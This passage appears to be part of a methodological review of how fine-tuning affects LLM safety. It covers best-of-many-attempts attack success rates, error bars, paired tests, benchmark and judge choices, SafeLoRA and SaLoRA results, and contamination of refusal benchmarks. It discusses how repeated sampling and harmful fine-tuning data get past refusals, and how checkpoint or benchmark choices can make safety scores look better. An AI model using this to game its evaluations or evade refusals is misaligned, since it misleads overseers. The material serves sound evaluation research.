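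Some averages did change a lot. DeepSeek-V3 gave unsafe responses to 18.9% of the standard requests but only 6.8% of the indirect questions. Part of that drop may have come from the rewording itself, because the judge rated only 82% of the indirect questions as keeping the harmful intent, compared with 92% to 94% for the other three rewordings.

The study has other limits. The test of random variation covered only two of the five models. All the rewordings were in English, Chinese or both, and three of the four came from machine translation, so they are not a representative sample of how people phrase things. Responses stopped at 256 tokens, which may have cut some off before they became harmful. Zhou and colleagues did not fine-tune any models, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning makes a model more sensitive to wording. The safest reading of a method paper's score is that it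 describes one wording of the requests, and that the starting and tuned models need to receive the same wording.

### Allowing more attempts

Suppose that a model answers a harmful request with probability p each time someone sends it. If the attempts are independent, the model refuses all K of them with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

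If a model refuses a request 99% of the time, the probability that it answers at least once in 90 independent tries is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%.

A single-attempt rate isn't enough to predict the rate over many attempts. For example, two models could both have a single-attempt ASR of 1%, but model A answers each request 1% of the time, while model B always answers one request in a hundred and never answers the others. After 90 attempts at each request, model A's ASR would be about 60% and model B's would still be 1%.

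Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect in a real model. They gave Llama 2 13B Chat 100 harmful requests under 49 sampling settings, with 49 responses to each request under each setting. The single-attempt ASR stayed at around 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that the model answered at least once in 49 attempts rose as the settings became more random. At higher temperatures, the model became less likely to answer many of the requests it had been answering, while more of the requests it had always refused now had a small chance of success, which added up over many attempts.

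Chouldechova's group repeated the test on Llama 2 7B Chat with 160 unmodified requests. At a high temperature, the model answered 83% of them at least once in 50 attempts. The study that the requests came from had reported 31% with one attempt, and 88% for its most successful jailbreak with about 50 attempts. These figures are only roughly comparable because the judges and settings differed, and the group also notes that many of the requests were not clearly harmful. Still, most of the jailbreak's apparent advantage over plain requests could have come from the extra attempts.

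Comparing a success rate from many tries with one from a single try can make one method look much better than another. In a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise, one jailbreak had an attack success rate of 89% and an older one 31%. The first figure came from the most promising of 392 responses to each request, and the second from a single response.

The single-attempt rate estimates how often a person who asks once gets a harmful answer, while the best-of-many rate estimates how many requests someone could get answered by asking repeatedly. Either could be relevant to a method paper, but fine-tuning might change only one of them. Extra attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless responses, and its errors were independent, a perfectly safe model would have an ASR of about 60% after 90 attempts.

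### What an error bar should cover

Many papers give a safety score without an error bar, or with one that covers only part of the randomness. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two parts. Data noise arises because a benchmark contains one set of questions and not another, equally good set. Prediction noise arises because the same model can give different answers to the same question. For a single trained model, the two add up:

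$$\text{total variance} = \text{data variance} + \text{prediction variance}$$

The spread across five runs of a benchmark measures only prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same questions. If the model gave the same answers every time, the spread would be zero, even on a benchmark of ten questions.

A method paper also has to account for the training seed. Wang notes that randomness in the answers affects each question separately, so it averages out over many questions, but that randomness from the training seed does not. Each seed produces one model, and if that model refuses less readily than usual, it may do so on most of the benchmark. Testing it on more requests gives a more precise score for that model but doesn't show how a model from another training run would score.

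Suppose that refusal rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation of τ. If p is the average refusal rate over S training runs and N requests, its standard error is roughly

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{S} + \frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

This slightly overstates the error when there are several runs, because averaging them also reduces the randomness in the answers. The table shows the result for a refusal rate of 90% and a τ of 3 points.

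| Training runs | Requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 520 | 3.3 points |
| 1 | 5,200 | 3.0 points |
| 5 | 520 | 1.9 points |

Using ten times as many requests barely reduces the error, while using five training runs cuts it by more than 40%. If τ, the variation between training runs, were only half a point, adding requests would reduce the error more than adding runs. A researcher who trains only once cannot estimate τ.

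In its paper checklist, NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, asks authors to state which sources of variation their error bars capture, how they calculated the bars, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. The checklist, which appears in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), also warns against symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values. This happens easily with safety scores. If a model answers 1 of 100 harmful requests, the usual formula gives a 95% interval from about −1% to 3%. The Wilson interval, which Zhou's group used for some of its figures, runs from 0.2% to 5.4%.

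*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a recent paper by Messing, which found that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, so the true ones are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. An error bar will also be too small if researchers treat related prompts, such as Zhou's five wordings of each request, as independent. The usual remedy is to estimate the error by repeatedly drawing random samples of requests, keeping all five wordings of each one together.

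### Comparing two models on the same requests

Comparing the starting model and the tuned model request by request removes much of the data noise, because the same requests tend to be difficult for both. Miller recommended such paired comparisons for language models in 2024, and Wang's paper builds on that advice.

Suppose that both models respond to 200 harmful requests, with these results:

| | Tuned model refuses | Tuned model answers |
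|---|---|---|
| **Starting model refuses** | 175 | 11 |
| **Starting model answers** | 2 | 12 |

The starting model answered 14 of 200 requests (7.0%) and the tuned model answered 23 (11.5%). If each model had been tested on a separate set of 200 requests, the standard error of the 4.5-point difference would be 2.9 points. The 95% interval would run from about −1 to 10 points, so the change would not be statistically significant.

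The paired analysis, called McNemar's test, ignores the 187 requests on which the models behaved the same way. Of the 13 others, 11 changed from refused to answered and 2 changed the other way. With even odds for each change, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 11 to 2 is

$$2 \times \frac{1 + 13 + 78}{2^{13}} \approx 0.022$$

The numbers 1, 13 and 78 count the ways to choose zero, one or two of the 13 changes to go in the less common direction, and the factor of 2 is there because either direction could be the less common one. A result at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The standard error of the difference falls to 1.8 points, and the interval becomes 1 to 8 points. On the same responses, the paired test detects a loss of safety that the unpaired test misses.

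Pairing can help even more when researchers also average several answers to each question. In Wang's example, two models with an accuracy of around 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, typically have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test. That falls to 8 points in a paired test, and to 2 to 4 points in a paired test with averaged answers. All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so the gain may be different for refusal benchmarks.

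A paired test can still miss a real effect if few labels change. In half of Zhou's 20 comparisons, the label changed for about 26 requests or fewer. With 26 changes, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if at least about 78% of changes tended to go in the same direction.

The test also applies only to the two models in it. In the example, it shows that this tuned model answers more harmful requests than the starting model. It doesn't show that the method usually has this effect. Suppose the researchers train four more models with new seeds and find that ASR changes by +1.0, −0.5, +3.0 and +2.0 points, in addition to the original +4.5. The average change is 2.0 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9 across the five runs. With so few runs, the 95% interval uses a multiplier of 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96:

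$$2.0 \pm 2.78 \times \frac{1.9}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 2.0 \pm 2.4$$

The interval runs from −0.4 to 4.4 points, so the average effect of the method could be zero, even though the first model was significantly less safe. The interval also applies only to these 200 requests and would be wider for harmful requests in general. The paper would have reported more than twice the average loss if it had used only the first run, and a small improvement if it had used only the third.

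## Does the verdict on a method survive a different benchmark or training goal?

Even an average over many training seeds applies to only one benchmark, one judge and one way of training. Most method papers use only one of each. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council varied all three to see whether the conclusions held.

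They tuned the chat versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B separately on five harmless datasets: Alpaca, GSM8K, ARC (multiple-choice school science), BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a passage) and Science10k (science questions with worked reasoning). For each model and dataset they tried four LoRA settings, combining a rank of 16 or 64 with trainable matrices attached either to two parts of each attention layer or to all linear layers. Each run lasted five epochs, with one checkpoint per epoch, which makes 20 checkpoints for each model and dataset, or 400 in all.

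The checkpoints responded to 1,840 harmful prompts: 440 from SORRY-Bench, 700 from the BeaverTails evaluation set, 200 from XSTest, and 500 from BeaverTails-Intent. The researchers built BeaverTails-Intent by using GPT-4o to select prompts with plainly harmful intent from a larger BeaverTails collection. Llama Guard 3 classified whether responses were harmful, and SORRY-Bench's classifier determined whether the model had complied.

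### Safer on one list, less safe on another

After tuning on GSM8K, Llama-8B gave far fewer harmful responses than its starting model on SORRY-Bench, but more on BeaverTails-Intent. Llama Guard judged the responses on both benchmarks. A method paper would have reported that arithmetic training made the model safer if it had used only SORRY-Bench, or less safe if it had used only BeaverTails-Intent.

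The cause isn't clear. SORRY-Bench gives unqualified advice as much weight as violent crime, while BeaverTails-Intent contains only openly malicious requests, so the model may have become safer on one kind of request and less safe on the other.

Pooling the lists doesn't solve the problem, because the pooled rate depends on how many prompts each list contributes. Suppose a model's harmful rate falls from 10% to 6% on the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts and rises from 3% to 6% on the 500 BeaverTails-Intent prompts. The pooled rate barely changes, going from 6.3% to 6.0%.

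Public models show similar reversals. *Safety Direction Adapter* compared chat models with modified versions that people had shared online. One version of Llama-3.2-1B, tuned to call software functions, scored 5.7 points worse than the original on general misuse tests but 4.3 points better on tests of whether it would help with cyberattacks.

Measured harmfulness also depends on how many epochs a model is trained for. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' runs, harmfulness generally rose during the first epoch or two and then fell. By the fifth epoch, both 8B models were about as harmful as before tuning, and Qwen-4B, which had started at 27%, was safer. Only Llama-1B ended up more harmful on average. A paper that reports results after one epoch of training would therefore tend to show more damage than one that reports them after five. The researchers don't know why safety recovers.

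Changing the judge can also reverse a trend. For Llama-1B, compliance rose while measured harmfulness fell. In the models tuned on Alpaca, compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, which suggests that many responses answered the request safely. The two measures agreed more closely in larger models. The researchers suspect that small models write less coherent responses, which are harder to judge accurately.

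### One-letter answers

Correct answers are single letters in ARC and "True" or "False" in BoolQ. Some models tuned on these datasets began to answer everything in these formats. When a prompt asked for a guide to destroying evidence of a murder, a Llama-8B model tuned on BoolQ replied "FALSE", and Llama Guard labelled the reply unsafe.

Llama Guard misclassified many other replies of this kind in the same way, probably because they look nothing like the conversations it was trained on. These errors greatly inflated the harmful rates. After tuning on ARC, the rate for the most accurate Qwen-4B checkpoint rose from 27.0% to 48.7%, and the rate for Qwen-8B rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that Llama Guard was scoring a lack of capability as a lack of safety.

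Other judges would make different mistakes. If a model answered every harmful request with "C", keyword matching would find no refusal phrases and report an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. SORRY-Bench's classifier is supposed to count only responses that directly help with the request, so it should report a rate near zero. A reader couldn't tell from either figure that the model had stopped holding conversations. One-word replies can also be harmful, since answering "True" to a bigoted claim endorses it.

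To catch such cases, the researchers recommend always reporting perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

Here N is the number of tokens in the response, and the token probabilities p come from a separate, older model, GPT-2. Odd or broken text has high perplexity. Among the Qwen-4B checkpoints, average harmfulness rose with perplexity. But a fluent reply on the wrong subject would have low perplexity, so the measure can't replace reading a few dozen responses. Reading them would reveal one-letter answers within a minute.

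The researchers also suggest rewriting the safety prompts in the format of the training task. That would suit a model that will only answer multiple-choice questions, but the scores wouldn't be comparable with those from open-ended prompts. The researchers cite work by Chen and colleagues in which models that refuse an open-ended request don't reliably refuse its multiple-choice version.

### How SafeLoRA works

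Vishnubhotla's group then tested whether these choices affect the verdict on a method meant to preserve safety. They used SafeLoRA, which Hsu, Lin and colleagues designed in *Safe LoRA* (2024) to repair models already tuned with LoRA. It needs no extra training or data, only the weights of the chat model and of the pre-trained model it came from.

For each layer, SafeLoRA subtracts the pre-trained weights from the chat weights. The difference, V, records what chat and safety training changed. The method then uses V to filter the LoRA update, ΔW:

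$$V = W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{pre-trained}}, \qquad C = \frac{VV^\top}{\lVert V \rVert_F}, \qquad \Delta W_{\text{filtered}} = C\,\Delta W$$

The double bars stand for the overall size of V. Multiplying by C gives more relative weight to the parts of the update that point in directions chat training changed a lot. SafeLoRA then measures how similar the filtered update is to the original, where 1 means they point the same way. If the similarity is below a threshold, it uses the filtered update for that layer. Otherwise it keeps the original update.

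The method is based on a guess that the updates that stray from V are the ones that damage safety. V also contains everything else that chat training taught, such as following instructions, so it is only a rough guide to safety.

The researcher also chooses the threshold, which determines how many layers are filtered. Filtering more layers tends to make the model safer but worse at its task. On a set of dialogue summaries mixed with harmful examples, Hsu and colleagues filtered about 11% of layers in Llama 2 and about 35% in Llama 3. For models tuned only on harmful examples, they filtered every layer.

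### The safest checkpoint or the most accurate one

Vishnubhotla and colleagues report two SafeLoRA checkpoints for each model and dataset, the one with the lowest harmful rate and the one with the highest task accuracy. For plain LoRA, they report only the most accurate one. The table shows two of the 16 combinations.

| Checkpoint | Llama-8B, GSM8K: accuracy | Llama-8B, GSM8K: harmful | Qwen-8B, Science10k: accuracy | Qwen-8B, Science10k: harmful |
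|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.94% | 5.11% | 23.73% | 6.80% |
| Plain LoRA, most accurate | 68.46% | 6.93% | 77.73% | 5.71% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate | 67.78% | 3.18% | 75.93% | 9.74% |
| SafeLoRA, safest | 49.73% | 2.50% | 67.80% | 6.57% |

On GSM8K, plain LoRA raised Llama-8B's accuracy by 22.5 points. The safest SafeLoRA checkpoint kept only 3.8 of those points (17%), so it is safe partly because it hardly learned the task. The most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint kept 97% of the gain and still had less than half the harmful rate of plain LoRA. A reader who saw only harmful rates would prefer the safest checkpoint, although its harmful rate is just 0.7 points lower than the most accurate one's and its accuracy is 18 points lower.

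Even that 0.7-point difference may be due to chance. Its standard error on 1,840 prompts is about 0.55 points. The checkpoint also has the lowest score of 20, and the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be low partly by luck. If all 20 checkpoints had a true rate of 3.18% and independent errors, the lowest would score about 2.4% on average. Every checkpoint was tested on the same prompts, so the errors aren't independent and the effect of luck is probably smaller.

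For Qwen-8B on Science10k, SafeLoRA's most accurate checkpoint was nearly 2 points less accurate than plain LoRA's and had a higher harmful rate (9.7% versus 5.7%). Even SafeLoRA's safest checkpoint was more harmful than that plain LoRA checkpoint, which was chosen for accuracy.

How safe SafeLoRA looks across the 16 combinations depends on how checkpoints are chosen. Its safest checkpoint has a lower harmful rate than plain LoRA's most accurate one in 15 of them, but that comparison favours SafeLoRA because only its checkpoints were selected for safety. When the most accurate checkpoint is used for both, SafeLoRA is safer in ten combinations, less safe in four, and within 0.03 points in two. The four combinations where it is less safe all involve 8B models, on Science10k and BoolQ. The paper describes SafeLoRA as improving safety for both Llama models, but two of these four are for Llama-8B.

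Some of the ten wins are also doubtful. Four are on ARC, where SafeLoRA cut Qwen-4B's harmful rate from 48.7% to 5.8%. It also made the replies more coherent, so much of that drop may come from Llama Guard no longer having to judge single letters. The four wins on GSM8K don't have this problem and are the best evidence for the method. Both Qwen models also became more accurate there.

### How many scores could a paper have reported?

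For one model and one dataset, the study had four LoRA settings, five epochs, four benchmarks and two judges:

$$4 \times 5 \times 4 \times 2 = 160$$

An ordinary method paper would report one of these 160 scores. Its authors might take the LoRA settings from a tutorial, stop after three epochs because an earlier paper did, and use the benchmark and judge that came with someone else's code. Each choice is reasonable, and the authors may never learn that a different one would have reversed their conclusion. Readers can't tell either, because the paper contains nothing to compare the score with.

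If a method has no effect on safety, about half of the teams that test it once will find a small improvement by chance. Those teams are probably more likely than the others to write a paper about safety. This can distort the literature even if no team tries several options and hides the bad ones.

Sometimes authors choose a setting because it shows the problem they want to solve. Hsu and colleagues tuned Llama 2 on Alpaca but left out the same test for Llama 3. They explain that Llama 3's ASR rose by only about 3 points at a sensible learning rate, and that a higher rate would have ruined the model's usefulness. The explanation is reasonable, but it means the paper's only Alpaca results come from a model that tuning badly damaged. Someone tuning Llama 3 on Alpaca could easily conclude that they need a repair, even though the damage to their model would be small.

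### SafeLoRA and SaLoRA on the same model

SaLoRA, from Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, is another well-known way to preserve safety. It acts during training. Before tuning, the researchers run about 300 harmful prompts with safe responses through the model and record each layer's output. They find the 32 main directions in those outputs, collect them in a matrix U, and train the LoRA matrices behind a fixed filter:

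$$W' = W + (I - UU^\top)BA$$

(The full version also subtracts the starting values of B and A, so the model is unchanged when training begins.) The filter removes any part of the update along those 32 directions, which the researchers associate with refusing. SaLoRA thus keeps updates away from the directions it links to safety, whereas SafeLoRA pulls updates towards those it links to safety. The two methods identify these directions differently, so both could work, but one method's success isn't evidence that the other works.

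Both papers tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, so their results ought to be comparable.

| | Hsu and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA rank | 8 | 16 and 32 |
| Epochs | 5 | 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.0002 |
| Harmful requests | 11 categories from company usage policies | 30% of AdvBench |
| Judge | List of refusal phrases | Llama Guard 3 |
| Harmful or unrefused, plain LoRA | 86.7% | 23.7% and 31.7% |
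| Harmful or unrefused, SafeLoRA | 6.7% | 15.7% and 14.5% |
| Harmful or unrefused, SaLoRA | not tested | 3.5% and 4.4% |

In Hsu's tests, SafeLoRA removed 92% of the failures that plain LoRA left, but in Li's it removed 34% at rank 16 and 54% at rank 32. The papers also report different amounts of damage from plain LoRA itself.

The choice of judge probably explains a good part of that disagreement. Hsu and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate harmfulness from 1 to 5, and plain LoRA averaged 2.25. At most 31% of its responses can have scored 5, because a larger share would push the average above 2.25 even if all the others scored 1. Most of the 86.7% that contained no refusal phrase therefore scored below 5, and 31% is close to the Llama Guard result in Li's study.

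Later researchers who ran both SafeLoRA and SaLoRA didn't agree on a winner. *CSULoRA* used training data with 5% harmful examples. On Llama-3.2-3B, the ASR was 60.6% with plain LoRA, 62.1% with SafeLoRA and 40.6% with SaLoRA. On Gemma-3-4B, the corresponding rates were 48.9%, 4.0% and 54.6%. SafeLoRA lowered the ASR sharply on Gemma but not at all on Llama, while SaLoRA lowered it somewhat on Llama but not on Gemma. Each result comes from a single seed, but seed variation is unlikely to explain the 58-point gap between SafeLoRA's two results. The threshold might explain it, because *CSULoRA* used SafeLoRA's default of 0.5 for both models, and Hsu's results suggest that different models need different amounts of filtering.

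*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) found that tuning a 3B Llama model on harmless data raised its refusal rate from 82% to 95% with plain LoRA and to 99% with SaLoRA. When 5% of the training examples were harmful, SaLoRA still had an attack success rate of 84%. *HyperSafe* (2026), by contrast, reports that LoRA tuning raised average harmful rates from 1–5% to 19–31%. A method that prevents damage can therefore look essential in one paper and almost pointless in another, depending on whether tuning without it reduces safety.

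The training data can reverse a ranking. Hossain and colleagues tested Lisa, a method that alternates between training on the user's task and on safety examples. On harmless data, Lisa's ASR reached 39%, while plain LoRA and another defence ranged from 12% to 25%. When 30% of the examples in Alpaca were harmful, Lisa did much better than plain LoRA, with an ASR of 18.6% against 38.5%. Most defence papers add harmful examples to the training data, so their rankings may not apply to an ordinary method paper that tunes on arithmetic.

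### Choosing the checkpoint by task performance

Vishnubhotla and colleagues propose that researchers choose their training settings by task performance, as practitioners usually do, and only then measure safety. This reduces the 20 checkpoints to one, so researchers can no longer pick a rank or an epoch that happens to look safe. It also means that the safety score describes a model someone might use, unlike the GSM8K checkpoint with 49.7% accuracy.

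With four benchmarks and two judges, there are still eight possible scores. The difference in accuracy can also be too small to justify choosing one version over another. On BoolQ, the most accurate SafeLoRA version of Llama-8B scored 90.69% and the safest scored 90.44%, a difference of four questions out of 1,600. Their harmful rates were 10.0% and 7.1%, compared with 5.1% for the starting model. Under a rule that always picks the most accurate version, a difference of four questions would determine whether the model looks nearly twice as harmful as its starting model or only somewhat more harmful.

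Accuracy also doesn't measure whether a model can still hold a conversation. Qwen-4B reached 86.9% on ARC, and choosing by accuracy alone would select that checkpoint despite its incoherent replies to safety prompts. Accuracy is also a poor basis for setting SafeLoRA's threshold, because filtering usually lowers accuracy somewhat, so this rule would tend to favour filtering nothing, which is plain LoRA.

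Picking each method's most accurate checkpoint doesn't make the methods equally capable. For Llama-8B on GSM8K, the two methods were within a point of each other in accuracy, so the lower harmful rate is a real advantage. For Llama-1B on Science10k, SafeLoRA's harmful rate was 2.5 points lower, but its accuracy was also 8 points lower. It may have been safer only because the model had learned less, since undoing the training completely would restore the starting model's safety.

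In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) instead ask which method performs best on the task among those that keep harm at the level of a safety-trained reference model. In one test, they gave Qwen-3.5-4B extra safety training and then tuned it on a mixture of half GSM8K problems and half harmful examples, with three seeds per method. SafeLoRA had a harmful rate of 35.8%, almost the same as the reference model's 35.0%, while plain tuning reached 63.7%. But SafeLoRA's GSM8K accuracy was 13.5%, less than half the original model's 28% without any tuning. SaLoRA reached 65.5% accuracy but gave no protection.

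Entesari and Fazlyab's method kept harm at 36.0% with an accuracy of 26.7%. They present this as a success because the reference model's accuracy was only 17% after its extra safety training. But 26.7% is still slightly below the original model's accuracy, so anyone who wanted a model that was better at arithmetic would have done better not to tune it. Matching on safety exposes this kind of failure, but it requires choosing a judge and a benchmark to define "equally safe", and the accuracy rule leaves those same choices open.

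Choosing a checkpoint by accuracy is hardest in general instruction tuning, where no answer is simply correct. Vishnubhotla and colleagues leave Alpaca out of their comparison of SafeLoRA and LoRA for this reason, even though most earlier work on fine-tuning and safety uses it. One substitute for accuracy is MT-Bench, on which GPT-4 scores open-ended conversations from 1 to 10. But in Hsu and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 scored 6.31 before tuning and 5.06 after tuning on Alpaca, so a researcher who chose the checkpoint with the highest MT-Bench score would choose the untuned model.

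*CSULoRA* ran into a related problem. Its first measure compared the wording of responses with reference answers, and models scored about the same before and after tuning. *CSULoRA* then switched to IFEval, which checks by program whether a response obeys explicit constraints, and trained on examples of the same kind. With this setup, plain LoRA raised Llama-3.2-3B's score from 73.6% to 83.0%, a clear gain to hold constant while comparing safety. The new goal is narrower, because obeying checkable constraints is only a small part of what people want from instruction tuning, and it provides little evidence about a model tuned for tone or style.

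Researchers without a usable accuracy measure could instead agree on the training settings in advance. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for image-generating models, does this and found that the safety methods it tested kept the same ranking when the learning rate changed by a factor of 100. That is encouraging, but the result covers only one setting, and *CSULoRA* used identical training settings for Llama and Gemma and still reached opposite verdicts on SafeLoRA.

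## Was the model trained on the test?

If a mathematics test leaks into a model's training data, the model can repeat memorised answers, and its score no longer shows that it can solve the problems. A leaked refusal benchmark has no answer key to memorise. The right response to every harmful request on the list is some kind of refusal, and a refusal is still correct if the model was trained on that request. But readers take a 99% refusal rate on AdvBench as evidence about the many harmful requests that aren't on AdvBench, and training on the list may raise the score without making the model any better at refusing those.

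*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) makes a similar distinction for benchmarks in general. It counts earlier access to a test as contamination only if the access lets a model reach its score without using the ability the test is meant to measure. If a model was trained on all 520 AdvBench requests, its score is fair evidence that the model refuses those 520, but poor evidence that it refuses harmful requests in general.

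A leak can also lower a safety score. A leaked mathematics problem usually comes with the right answer, but a leaked harmful request may come with a harmful one, for instance in a log of real conversations. Training on that harmful answer teaches the model to comply.

### How benchmark prompts get into training

Sometimes a model is trained on test questions by accident. People try known jailbreaks and benchmark questions on chatbots, and researchers later release the conversations as training data. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of open models, compared public datasets with its own tests. LMSys Chat 1M, a large collection of real conversations, overlapped with 9.4% of HarmBench and 90.3% of Do-Anything-Now, a set of jailbreak prompts. The second figure is probably so high because many people paste in the same long jailbreak template and change only the request at the end.

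Researchers also build safety training sets and safety tests from the same public sources. *PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to refuse supportively, for example when the user is in a crisis. It drew its harmful prompts from 16 public benchmarks and later tested the model on SORRY-Bench, but 37 of the 440 requests in that test were also in the training data. Some researchers train on a benchmark deliberately. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* used SORRY-Bench to teach one of its models to refuse, so a later paper that started from this model would have to choose another test.

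A method can depend on benchmark prompts without using them as ordinary training examples. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 300 AdvBench requests to find directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to harmfulness and refusal, then trained the model to link the two. It tested the result on JailbreakBench instead of AdvBench. Splitting AdvBench between the method and the test would have been a weaker safeguard, because many requests in the test half would have near-duplicates in the other half. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that AdvBench and HarmBench contain considerably more near-duplicates than GSM8K samples of the same size.

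Researchers can tune a model to a test even without training on its prompts, by checking the score repeatedly and keeping whatever raises it. *Olmo 3* used six safety tests during training and kept four others aside until later. But only one of those four, StrongREJECT, resembles a refusal benchmark. The others cover toxic language, hazardous knowledge and social bias.

The judge can be tuned to the benchmark too. SORRY-Bench comes with its own fine-tuned judge, which Barmina and colleagues used. Such a judge may be very accurate on the kinds of response it was trained on but less accurate on a new style of refusal, such as the one their method teaches.

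### How much overlap have researchers found?

Few researchers have published direct counts for AdvBench or HarmBench. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) published one in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, a study of whether safety-related text at the very end of pre-training makes refusals last longer. They compared that text with three tests.

| Training data | Test | Share of the test that overlaps |
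|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues' safety text | AdvBench | 0.4% (2 of 520) |
| Lu and colleagues' safety text | XSTest, unsafe half | 1.5% (3 of 200) |
| Lu and colleagues' safety text | BeaverTails | 19.6% (196 of 1,000) |
| WildJailbreak | HarmBench | 6.3% |
| LMSys Chat 1M | HarmBench | 9.4% |
| *PSYCHOSAFE* training set | SORRY-Bench | 8.4% (37 of 440) |

The two HarmBench figures are not typical of public datasets because they come from *Tulu 3*, which lists only overlaps above 5%. The BeaverTails figure is high because Lu and colleagues built their text partly from BeaverTails.

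The size of the overlap limits how much it can distort a score. Suppose that a fraction f of the test prompts leaked, and that the model refuses a share r_seen of those and r_new of the others. Compared with a test of new prompts only, the leak raises the refusal rate by

$$f \times (r_{\text{seen}} - r_{\text{new}})$$

Leaked prompts can never raise the score by more than f, their share of the test. For Lu and colleagues, the two leaked AdvBench requests could add at most 0.4 points, while the BeaverTails overlap could add almost 20. If a model refused every leaked HarmBench request and 80% of the rest, an overlap of 6.3% would add about 1.3 points. That is enough to create a small apparent improvement in a method paper, but not to hide a collapse in safety. However, the formula counts only the leaked prompts that a check found, and checks miss some.

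### Checking for overlap

Suppose a benchmark includes the prompt "Write a fake five-star review for a restaurant that I have never visited". An exact-match check finds only identical prompts. *Tulu 3* used a looser rule, which flags a test prompt if eight-token runs shared with a training prompt cover more than half of it. The table applies both checks to five invented training prompts, counting each word as one token. The last column is a guess at the result of a third check, which converts each prompt into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and looks for close neighbours.

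| Training prompt | Exact match | Eight-word runs | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same sentence | Found | Found | Found |
| Write a fake five-star review for a restaurant that opened last week | Missed | Found (9 of 13 words) | Found |
| Write a fake five-star review for a hotel that I have never visited | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Make up some glowing praise for a café where I haven't eaten | Missed | Missed | Probably found |
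| How do websites spot fake restaurant reviews? | No match | No match | Possible false alarm |

Changing "restaurant" to "hotel" gets past the eight-word rule because it leaves matching runs of only seven and five words. The rule is especially weak for refusal benchmarks, where many requests are a single short sentence. A long mathematics problem with one number changed would still share many eight-word runs with the original.

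Embeddings catch more rewordings, but *Tulu 3* reports that it was hard to tell a paraphrase from a prompt on a similar subject when using them. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes using exact matching and eight-token runs first, then an embedding search. Someone still has to decide which of the close matches from that search count as leaks.

It therefore matters which check a paper used. Chua and colleagues report that one of their training sets overlaps with their tests "in topic but not in exact prompt". That rules out the first row of the table but not the next three.

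### Do learned refusals extend to new requests?

Removing prompts, even with a perfect check, wouldn't show whether the model had learned to refuse harmful requests in general or only those that resemble its training data. Angulo and colleagues distinguish five kinds of contamination and argue that keeping a test private prevents only the most direct one, in which the test items themselves leak. A new request can still follow a pattern the model has seen thousands of times. For a refusal benchmark, that pattern might be a blunt one-sentence demand for something obviously illegal.

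Barmina and colleagues removed the 37 leaked requests before scoring. On the remaining 403, the starting model, Qwen3.5-27B, complied with 17.1% and the tuned model with none, so the leaked prompts can't explain the perfect score. But the tuned model refused 17.0% of the unsafe requests in XSTest, against 59.0% for the starting model. It also refused fewer of the harmless ones, 3.6% against 13.2%. On this test, the tuned model was worse at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. d′, a measure of that separation, fell from about 1.3 to 0.8 when calculated from these rates.

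Barmina and colleagues think that the tuned model learned to refuse only requests on its five training topics, such as suicide and weapons. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model complied with nothing on SORRY-Bench, which has 44 categories, many of them far from those topics. The two benchmarks also had different judges, so a sympathetic reply that neither helps nor openly declines could count as safe on SORRY-Bench and as compliance on XSTest. Either way, a reader who saw only the SORRY-Bench result, even with the leaked prompts removed, would trust the model far too much.

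*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* provides evidence that refusals can extend beyond the training prompts. In one experiment, a model was trained on a mixture of harmless and harmful requests, with the same refusal as the answer to every harmful one. Within about 100 training steps, it gave that refusal almost word for word to both the harmful requests it had trained on and others held back from training. Replacing the refusal with an unrelated fixed sentence worked just as well. The model evidently learned to recognise a type of request and attach a stock response to it, without needing to memorise individual requests, so adding a few benchmark prompts to a large safety dataset may make little difference.

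However, the held-back requests came from the same dataset as the training requests. The paper also trained three pre-trained models on stock refusals, each with harmful requests from a different dataset, and tested them on AdvBench. The models still gave harmful responses to 24%, 42% and 49% of requests. The training did help. Llama Guard rated 45% of one model's responses unsafe, compared with 92.5% for a baseline without the refusal training. So the refusals partly carried over to another benchmark, but much less than to new prompts from the same source.

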